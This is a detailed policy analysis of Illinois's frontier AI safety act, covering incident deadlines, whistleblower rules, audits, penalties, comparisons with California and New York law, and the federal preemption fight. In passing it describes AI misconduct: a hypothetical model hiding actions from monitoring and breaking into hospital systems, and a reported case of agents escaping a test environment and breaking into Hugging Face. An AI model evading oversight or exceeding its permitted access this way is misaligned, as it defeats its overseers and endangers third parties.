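A frontier developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the agency and the attorney general. The 72 hours start when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another appropriate authority.

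The 72-hour deadline is much shorter than SB 3312's 15 days, but it achieves less than it might because the act kept that bill's narrow definition of an incident. The theft of a model's weights, for example, still counts only once it has led to death or bodily injury. A company must report an incident before any harm occurs only when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

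### Whistleblowers

The act's whistleblower rules mainly protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from telling the authorities or their managers about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and may not punish them for it. Large developers must also provide the anonymous internal reporting channel that SB 3261 proposed. Every quarter, they must share the reports with their officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

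Other employees have less protection. The act amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect anyone who discloses a violation in good faith, so an accountant who learned that a safety report was false could go to the attorney general. But the company would not have to offer the accountant the anonymous channel.

The drafting has two weaknesses. The act doesn't list retaliation among the violations that carry a civil penalty, so a fired safety researcher would probably have to rely on the Whistleblower Act. The act is also meant to keep employees' reports out of public records, but it refers to reports "made under Section 30", and the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Unless another exemption applied, someone could argue that the reports are public, which might expose the people who made them. The legislature could fix this by changing the reference to Section 20.

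### Penalties and other laws

Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. They apply when a large developer doesn't publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, skips the audit, doesn't report an incident or fails to follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers have duties under the act but face none of these penalties.

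From January 1, 2027, a large developer also needs a current disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The statement names the company's contacts and major owners. The companies that file share the cost of administering the act, and the agency can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

The act gives injured people no new right to sue, but it leaves their existing rights in place, which SB 3444 would not have done. If a frontier model contributed to a disaster, victims could still bring negligence claims, and a published audit showing that the developer had broken its promises would probably help them.

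The act bars cities and counties from regulating frontier models. The clause covers only those models, so it would not by itself stop Chicago from regulating customer service chatbots, for example. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the clause too broadly, as reserving AI regulation in general to the state.

A developer can also comply with the act by following a federal standard that the agency has designated, to the extent that it meets that standard. The agency must designate federal laws or guidance that require equivalent incident reports and independent audits and that address catastrophic risk in much the same way. The act therefore defers to federal law on more subjects than SB 3312 did, but a federal law that does not require audits would not qualify.

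### When the duties begin

The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, although Dougherty reported the date as January 1, 2028. Only the framework and audit requirements start in 2028. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, also describes two stages. Incident reports, transparency reports, disclosure statements and whistleblower protection all start in the first.

A large developer that releases a model in 2027 must summarize risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. This should cause little trouble, because California has required such a framework since January 2026.

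### An example

Suppose a company that trains frontier models earns $600 million in 2027, its first year above $500 million. It becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028, and releases a new frontier model on June 5. At 3 p.m. on June 20, its engineers conclude that the model has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring software during ordinary work, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. At 10 a.m. the next day, they discover that it has also broken into a hospital's systems and that patients could die.

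| Duty | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| File the disclosure statement and pay the fee | January 1, 2028 | $1,000 a day, plus the unpaid fee |
| Publish the framework | January 1, 2028 | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
| Hire an auditor | March 31, 2028 | The same |
| Publish the transparency report | June 5, 2028 | The same |
| Warn the police or another authority about the danger to patients | 10 a.m. on June 22, 2028 | The same |
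| Report the incident to the agency and the attorney general | 3 p.m. on June 23, 2028 | The same |
| Publish the audit summary and redacted report | 30 days after receiving the report | The same |

The company gets 90 days to find an auditor but no extra time to write its framework, so it would have to prepare the framework during 2027, before it knew its revenue for the year.

Now suppose the company reports the incident a week late, publicly claims in the meantime that its monitoring works well, and breaks a promise in its framework to shut down any model that deceives it. The act doesn't make clear whether the second and third of these violations count as later violations before a court has penalized the company. If they do, the maximum penalty is $7 million, a little over 1% of the company's annual revenue. If they don't, the maximum is $3 million.

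Either amount is small for a company of this size. Bad publicity and lawsuits from patients would probably worry it more. A developer with $400 million in revenue would have to report the same incident by the same deadlines but would face no penalty for failing to do so.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act late that year and its final version on March 27, 2026. All three state laws and SB 3312 use the same thresholds for computing power, revenue and catastrophic risk.

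| | SB 3312 as introduced | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Did not pass | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours in emergencies | 15 days; 24 hours in emergencies | 72 hours; 24 hours in emergencies | 72 hours; 24 hours in emergencies |
| Outside audit | None | None | None | Every year |
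| Whistleblower rules | None | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Disclosure statement | None | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| What a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act, if the federal standard includes audits |
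| Public computing cluster | ILCompute | CalCompute | None in the act | None |

Illinois's whistleblower rules resemble California's, and its 72-hour deadline, higher penalties and disclosure statements match those in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois added the audit itself.

Dougherty reported that New York requires a single audit when a company first becomes large enough for the law to apply, but this seems to be wrong. The final New York law has no section on audits, and *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that negotiators removed an audit requirement after months of heavy industry influence. In May 2026 a New York senator introduced a bill to add third-party verification to the law (New York State Senate, 2026), which would make little sense if the law already required it.

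### The votes and the companies' support

The bill met almost no opposition. It passed the Senate 52–5 on May 21, with only Republicans voting against it, and the House 110–0 on May 27. The only divided House vote was a 66–29 procedural vote on May 25 to suspend a rule, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). By the end of May, 32 of the 59 senators had sponsored the bill, including eight Republicans and Cunningham, who had sponsored SB 3444.

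Pritzker signed the bill in Chicago on July 6. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as July 7, but reporters covered the ceremony the day before.

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315. Anthropic also recommended changes to the bill, and its representatives attended the signing. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said that "enforceable accountability matters more than ever" as models grow more powerful, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

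OpenAI described its support as part of a plan for states to pass matching laws. Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) quotes Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, as saying such laws were "helping to create a de facto nationwide approach". OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

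OpenAI presented its move from SB 3444 to SB 315 as consistent, saying it had wanted matching standards all along and not the liability shield. That is a fair account of its position on standards, but the company reversed its position on liability when it endorsed a bill that expressly preserves victims' claims after initiating one that took them away.

Both companies could also support SB 315 without taking on much new work. California already required most of the same documents, and the New York legislature found that the major developers had been publishing frameworks voluntarily. The audit was the main new requirement, and both companies accepted it.

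### The dispute over audits

When SB 315 reached its first committee on May 13, it was vague about who could carry out an audit. Curran, the Senate Republican leader, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbor from doing one (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). Senators then added the requirements on competence, independence and confidentiality. Curran later became a co-sponsor, so the changes apparently satisfied him.

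TechNet remained dissatisfied. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told the committee on May 20 that private auditors would still make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those are rules about evidence and independence. They don't cover how to judge whether a company has properly tested a model's ability to help build a biological weapon.

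How subjective an audit is will depend largely on how precise the company's framework is. An auditor can check whether a company kept a promise to have two outside laboratories test every model before release, but if the company promised "appropriate" testing, the auditor has to decide what is appropriate. Companies could answer much of TechNet's objection by making precise promises. The act gives them a reason not to, because breaking a precise promise can cost up to $3 million and a vague one is hard to break. The act should have kept SB 3261's requirement that the auditor assess whether the plan is clear enough to check.

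TechNet's concern about certification is related to the shortage of auditors that the software industry raised in April. Didech said the House working group had looked into this and found a growing number of small specialist firms, as well as large accounting firms that could do the work. Delaying the audits until 2028 gives these firms about a year and a half from the act's passage to hire people who understand frontier models. It is hard to predict whether that is enough time, but Illinois won't need many auditors because only a handful of companies will need an audit.

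Under the act, as in financial auditing, the company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Banning fees that depend on the result doesn't remove this incentive. The state could have reduced it by assigning auditors or requiring companies to change them every few years.

Jeremy Kudon, who directs the American Innovators Network, called audits an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers, which would have to spend scarce capital on compliance. This argument against the audit fails because only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue need one, and they can afford lawyers. A hypothetical $2 million audit would cost such a company less than 0.4% of its annual revenue.

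Kudon replied to the point about revenue that $500 million "is actually not that much money" in an industry growing so fast. More companies will probably pass that threshold, especially since the act doesn't adjust it for inflation, but they won't be small by then. Kudon also said that start-ups adapting somebody else's large model could count as frontier developers. This is a better point, because the act counts the original training run as well as the fine-tuning and doesn't make clear whether a company that only fine-tunes a model is a frontier developer. But such a start-up would owe only the lighter duties, such as the basic transparency report and incident reports, and wouldn't need an audit.

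Kudon also complained that the audit broke with the idea of three states following one framework. After the signing he said that the rest of the law was "defensible" and close to California's, according to Reed (2026), in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*. But California's and New York's laws already differed before Illinois acted. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's law as another unique state standard, with a 72-hour deadline compared with California's 15 days. An audit is also easier to reconcile with other states' laws than a conflicting rule would be, because a company can publish the same framework in all three states and have an auditor check it for Illinois.

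Wisor, who helped shape the bill, thought the audit did too little. It tests whether a company follows its own framework, and he pointed out that a company could do everything it had promised and the model could still be "a risky thing to have out in the world". For example, a framework might allow the release of any model that correctly answers fewer than half of a set of questions about making nerve agents. If a model answered 45% correctly, the auditor would confirm that the company had followed its rule, even if that much help was enough to get people killed.

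Wisor is right, and the problem goes beyond the audit. The act left out SB 3261's minimum standard for safety plans and its ban on unreasonably dangerous models, so an auditor has no outside standard to apply. A compliance audit is still worth having, because a company under pressure to release a model before a rival does may be tempted to skip some of the tests it promised.

Wisor wanted the next law to let outside evaluators judge whether a model is ready for release. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called SB 315 a positive but modest development and worried that its low standards might become the long-term norm.

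Other governments are considering audits too. A Virginia law directs officials to study whether independent organizations could verify AI systems, and a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would have the federal government license such organizations to audit large frontier developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). A law like that draft might meet the audit condition in Illinois's clause on federal law.

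### What the state needs by January 2027

When the first duties begin on January 1, 2027, the emergency management agency has more to set up than the companies do. It needs a way for developers and the public to report incidents, a secure channel for summaries about internal use, a disclosure form, and an estimate of its costs so that it can charge each company its share. It must also set up a process for developers that want to follow a federal standard instead.

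The act gives the agency no general power to write rules, whereas New York's law gives its new AI office that power. Illinois companies therefore don't have to wait for rules, unlike employers under the state's law on AI in hiring. But if a company and the attorney general disagree about what "substantially complied" or "first violation" means, a court will have to decide.

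## The dispute over whether states should regulate AI

Industry witnesses at the April hearings often objected more to Illinois writing AI rules than to any particular rule. They advised the senators to leave AI to the federal government or, failing that, to copy other states. According to Schweikert, Jarrett Catlin of TechNet said the group's main worry was a patchwork of laws that would make Illinois a "compliance outlier".

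### The case against a patchwork

A company that offers software online usually has users in every state, so each new state law adds definitions, notices and deadlines for it to check. Emily Dickens of the Society for Human Resource Management counted 19 states that had started to regulate AI to some extent. If legal advice cost $20,000 per state, advice on 19 states' laws would cost $380,000. That is 19% of revenue for a start-up with $2 million in revenue, but less than 0.1% for a company with $500 million. Differing state laws can therefore protect the biggest companies from competition, even if no legislature intends this.

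State laws can also conflict. Ellman's April bill would have required companion chatbots to remind users every three hours that they were not talking to a human, while Edly-Allen's would have required a constant notice in text. If Illinois had passed one and Indiana the other, a company would have had to build two versions or follow the stricter rule everywhere. If it followed the stricter rule, one state's legislators would in effect be making rules for people who never voted for them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, compared this to a laboratory accident. "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment," he told Reason.

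A company can also avoid a state's law by not selling there. Sony, for example, doesn't sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois because of the state's biometric privacy law. Illinois has less than 4% of the country's population, so a small company might well decide it can do without customers there.

These costs are real, but no witness is known to have estimated them. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network complained to Schweikert about the expense for start-ups but gave no figure. Without an estimate, senators could hardly weigh a bill's cost against the harm it might prevent. The argument about small companies is also weak against the July act, whose expensive duties fall only on large developers. It is stronger against the bills on chatbots and personal data, many of which would have covered much smaller businesses.

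### Why Illinois went ahead

In April, Congress had passed no general AI law and the president had declared his opposition to broad regulation, so leaving AI to the federal government meant leaving it largely unregulated. The sponsors didn't claim that states were the best regulators. "The states shouldn't be doing this", Didech told NBC News in an interview that Ubiratã Online republished. He thought a federal approach would be best for catastrophic risks but said that Congress had not taken up the issue and the technology was developing too fast to wait.

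When he signed the act in July, Pritzker said that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation because many of them were "captive to special interests", according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*.

On frontier models, Illinois mostly followed the industry's other advice and copied California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine concluded that the three states had effectively set a national compliance standard, because the leading developers will offer their models in all three.

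Supporters of this strategy sometimes say the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, but there seems to be no published calculation behind that number. The states have about 21% of the country's population and about a quarter of its economic output, so the 40% would have to come from some other measure, such as where AI companies are based.

The strategy doesn't depend on the number, though. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, told Reason that any comprehensive AI law in California would probably become the national standard, because so many AI companies are based there and the market is so large. He meant this as a warning, but it also explains why matching laws work, since people in other states can read a safety framework that a company publishes for California.

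OpenAI, the largest company promoting the common framework, adopted the strategy openly. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told Politico in an interview republished by Encode that the company wanted big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard". In July, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) listed published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as the core of that standard. This conflicted with the position of Kudon, who two months earlier had attacked the Illinois audit as a break with the common framework.

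If every state could pass only what another state had already passed, no state could introduce a new requirement, a drawback Lehane didn't mention. Illinois would not have required audits, and New York would not have shortened California's deadline for incident reports. Lehane warned that additions could lead to "policy creep", but the Illinois provision he praised began as an addition to what other states had passed.

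Lehane's stronger argument was that states should not conduct highly technical reviews that federal experts, with access to classified systems, could do better. He is right about some tests, since nobody in Springfield can check whether a model can reveal secrets about building a nuclear weapon. But the Illinois act doesn't ask state officials to test models, so his argument applies more to what states should do next than to the act. Lehane also wanted states to keep experimenting with youth protection, electricity and AI education, which would leave many of the 47 April bills to the states.

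Three matching frontier safety laws do not reconcile the differences among state AI bills on other subjects. MultiState tracks thousands of state bills related to AI, and only a handful each session deal with catastrophic risks.

### The executive order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order makes the patchwork argument in much the same terms as TechNet. It also argues that some state laws force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models and that some regulate business beyond the state's borders. It calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and tells federal agencies to act against state laws until Congress passes such a standard.

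By late November 2026, the administration had carried out only part of the order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main federal attempts to override state AI laws as the order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

| Who | Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | January 10, 2026 | The Justice Department sued over Colorado's law; no court ruled on it before Colorado replaced it |
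| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Broadband Breakfast's account mentions no list |
| Commerce Department | Make states on the list ineligible for some broadband money | March 11, 2026 | No state is known to have lost money |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws | 90 days after the list | Depends on the list |
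| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal law on deception overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Asked for comments on a draft on July 1 |
| White House advisers | Recommend a law for Congress to pass | None | Published a framework on March 20 |

The broadband money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections in places that lack good ones. The order threatens only "non-deployment funds", the money left over after a state has paid for those connections, so it would not stop a rural county from getting connected. More broadly, the order directs every federal agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. A state with an AI law that conflicts with the order might have to promise not to enforce that law while it receives the money.

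### What the order can do to a state law

An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies and can't by itself override state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state law, and a regulation that an agency issues with authority from Congress can do the same. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast. The order also gives companies no right to enforce it, so OpenAI could not cite it as a reason to ignore an Illinois deadline. The Illinois act will take effect on January 1 unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

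The task force therefore needs another legal ground for each lawsuit, such as interstate commerce, which the order suggests. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have long read this as also limiting what states can do when Congress has not legislated, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state AI bills exceed this limit because they impose costs far beyond the state's borders in return for small local benefits. They added that inaction by Congress doesn't entitle states to fill the gap with sweeping laws.

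The last point is only partly right. States don't need permission from Congress to protect their residents, and the limit mainly stops them from favoring local businesses over those from other states. The Illinois act treats a developer in Chicago the same as one in San Francisco. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost. Preventing a chemical attack in Chicago would also have a substantial local benefit.

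The First Amendment is probably a stronger basis for a challenge. The order tells the Commerce Department to look for laws that may unconstitutionally force AI companies to disclose information, and disclosure is most of what the Illinois act requires. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate content. A developer could argue that being required to describe its views on catastrophic risk is similar. But the law firm Akerman compares the act to federal securities law, which has made companies disclose their risks to investors for decades. The act also does not classify model outputs as good or bad.

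Illinois's older law on AI in hiring may be more open to federal challenge than the new act. The order singles out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", arguing that the ban could make models produce false results to avoid a different impact on protected groups. Illinois's ban also covers unintended discrimination, so if the administration's theory is right about Colorado, it could apply to Illinois too. But an employer can usually comply by not using a biased tool, which doesn't require any model to give a false answer.

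### The exceptions and the April bills

The order exempts state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, and the state's own purchase and use of AI, but only from the legislation that White House advisers were to draft. The exemptions don't bind the task force or the Commerce Department. The text doesn't mention fraud or consumer protection, though news reports often describe the order as sparing laws on fraud, consumers and children. The White House said separately that it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The administration could change that policy at any time.

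| April bills | Exempt under the order's text? | Covered by the White House's statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Children online: SB 3945, SB 3977, SB 4046 | Yes | Yes |
| Companion chatbots: SB 3262, SB 3368, SB 3384 | Only the rules protecting minors | Probably, as consumer protection |
| Data centers: SB 2181, SB 3830, SB 4016 | Mostly | Not mentioned |
| Fraud, tickets and pricing: SB 2823, SB 3602, SB 2255 | No | Yes |
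| Personal data: SB 2875, SB 3890 | No | Probably |
| Frontier models: SB 3261 | Only the half on children | Only the half on children |
| Frontier models: SB 3312 | No | No |

Cunningham's SB 3444 needed no exemption, because it offered companies protection without imposing duties on them. The exemption for a state's own use of AI would have mattered little in April, because the agenda hardly covered such use.

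SB 3312, the forerunner of the July act, was therefore among the April bills with the least protection. This doesn't seem to have worried its sponsor, Edly-Allen, who told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News that Illinois was "pretty independent". Most Republican senators also voted for the act, despite the order from a president of their own party.

### The suit over Colorado's law

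No suit or funding cut against Illinois is known as of December 2026. Colorado is the only state the Justice Department is known to have challenged in court over an AI law, and reports conflict even on that. The Associated Press wrote in mid-June that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state's AI law. But Broadband Breakfast reports that the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's law before the state replaced it in May. Broadband Breakfast's account is probably right, since it is later and more specific.

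Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the replacement on May 14. It relies mainly on notices to the people affected, and EPIC said it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may have sped up the change, although Polis had expressed reservations about the original law when he signed it in 2024. No court had ruled, so the administration's legal theories remained untested. The case showed that a state might back down before a court rules, and the threat of a suit may be enough to make a legislature do so if it already has doubts about a law.

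In a draft policy statement of July 1, the FTC said that federal law implicitly overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even a final version would not cancel an Illinois statute, because a policy statement only gives an agency's view of the law. Courts aren't bound by that view, though a judge could find the reasoning persuasive.

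### Proposals in Congress

Only Congress can settle the matter nationally. In its framework of March 20, which has no legal force, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", as quoted in eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*. The White House also opposed vague standards and open-ended liability, according to Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It wanted more regulation to cover children, including age checks for AI services they are likely to use, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In April, the computer industry's trade association warned about the privacy risks of such checks.

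Republicans disagreed on the details. Two days before the framework appeared, Sen. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had released a draft "Trump America AI Act". The law firm Alston & Bird found that the draft generally followed the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability, and would have repealed Section 230.

The most important proposal came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their first draft, in June, would have overridden state AI laws for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it would also have written existing federal AI programs into law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced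 AI. Leading members of both parties attacked it, while Lehane called many of its provisions thoughtful.

The two then introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure of risks, outside audits and incident reports. Those are the three main parts of the Illinois act. A court might read the word "new" as sparing laws that states had already passed.

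Most of Illinois's other AI laws and bills would survive the FRONTIER Act, which would preserve laws that apply to everybody, such as ordinary tort law, along with rules for companies that deploy AI, protections for minors and states' own purchasing rules. Ellman's SB 316 on companion chatbots would probably be safe where it regulates the company running the chatbot. It might be less safe if that company also developed the model, because a court could treat the rule as an obligation on a developer.

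### The attorneys general, Pritzker and the midterms

Twenty-six attorneys general wrote to Congress on September 23 asking for immediate regulation of AI. The signers were Kwame Raoul of Illinois and the attorneys general of 23 other states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) calls the coalition bipartisan, though nearly all the signers were Democrats.

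They wrote partly because OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They wanted federal oversight of safety testing, international cooperation on the pace of development, and government-led responses to incidents, with the findings made public. They also wanted Congress to leave state laws alone and let state officials enforce the federal rules.

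In the letter, the attorneys general accept much of the industry's case. A state can't negotiate with other countries, and 50 separate testing programs would waste the time of scarce experts. But they reject the idea that federal rules must replace state ones. They have an obvious interest in keeping their own powers, and only Raoul's office can sue for the main penalties under the Illinois act. Still, a federal agency can lose staff or become less willing to enforce the rules after an election, and state enforcement would partly protect against that.

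Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections on November 3. Six days later, Pritzker published a 200-point agenda for the new Congress that included federal rules on privacy, AI safety and data centers, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal* (2026). This is consistent with his criticism of Congress in July for leaving regulation to states. Federal rules would also help in Illinois, where the legislature had failed to pass either a general privacy law or the main data center bill.

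The election makes it much less likely that Congress will simply override state laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is now possible. But Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and Democrats don't have the two-thirds majorities to override him. A strong federal law would therefore need Trump's support, and he has spent a year trying to weaken state laws. Some Republicans do support regulation. AEI's October report, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), called mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

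Trahan moved closer to the states' position after the election. On November 19 she published a summary of the FRONTIER Act that called for "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. Illinois could then probably keep its audit requirement if the federal law had none.

If the federal law did require audits, it could be difficult to tell whether its rule or Illinois's was more protective. Suppose it required an audit every two years by a federally licensed firm. Illinois requires one every year but has no licensing system, so its audits would be more frequent and possibly less expert. Developers would argue that the federal rule was more protective, and Raoul would argue that Illinois's was. Unless Congress specified who decides, companies would face years of lawsuits over which rule applied, much the same uncertainty that Catlin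 complained about in April.
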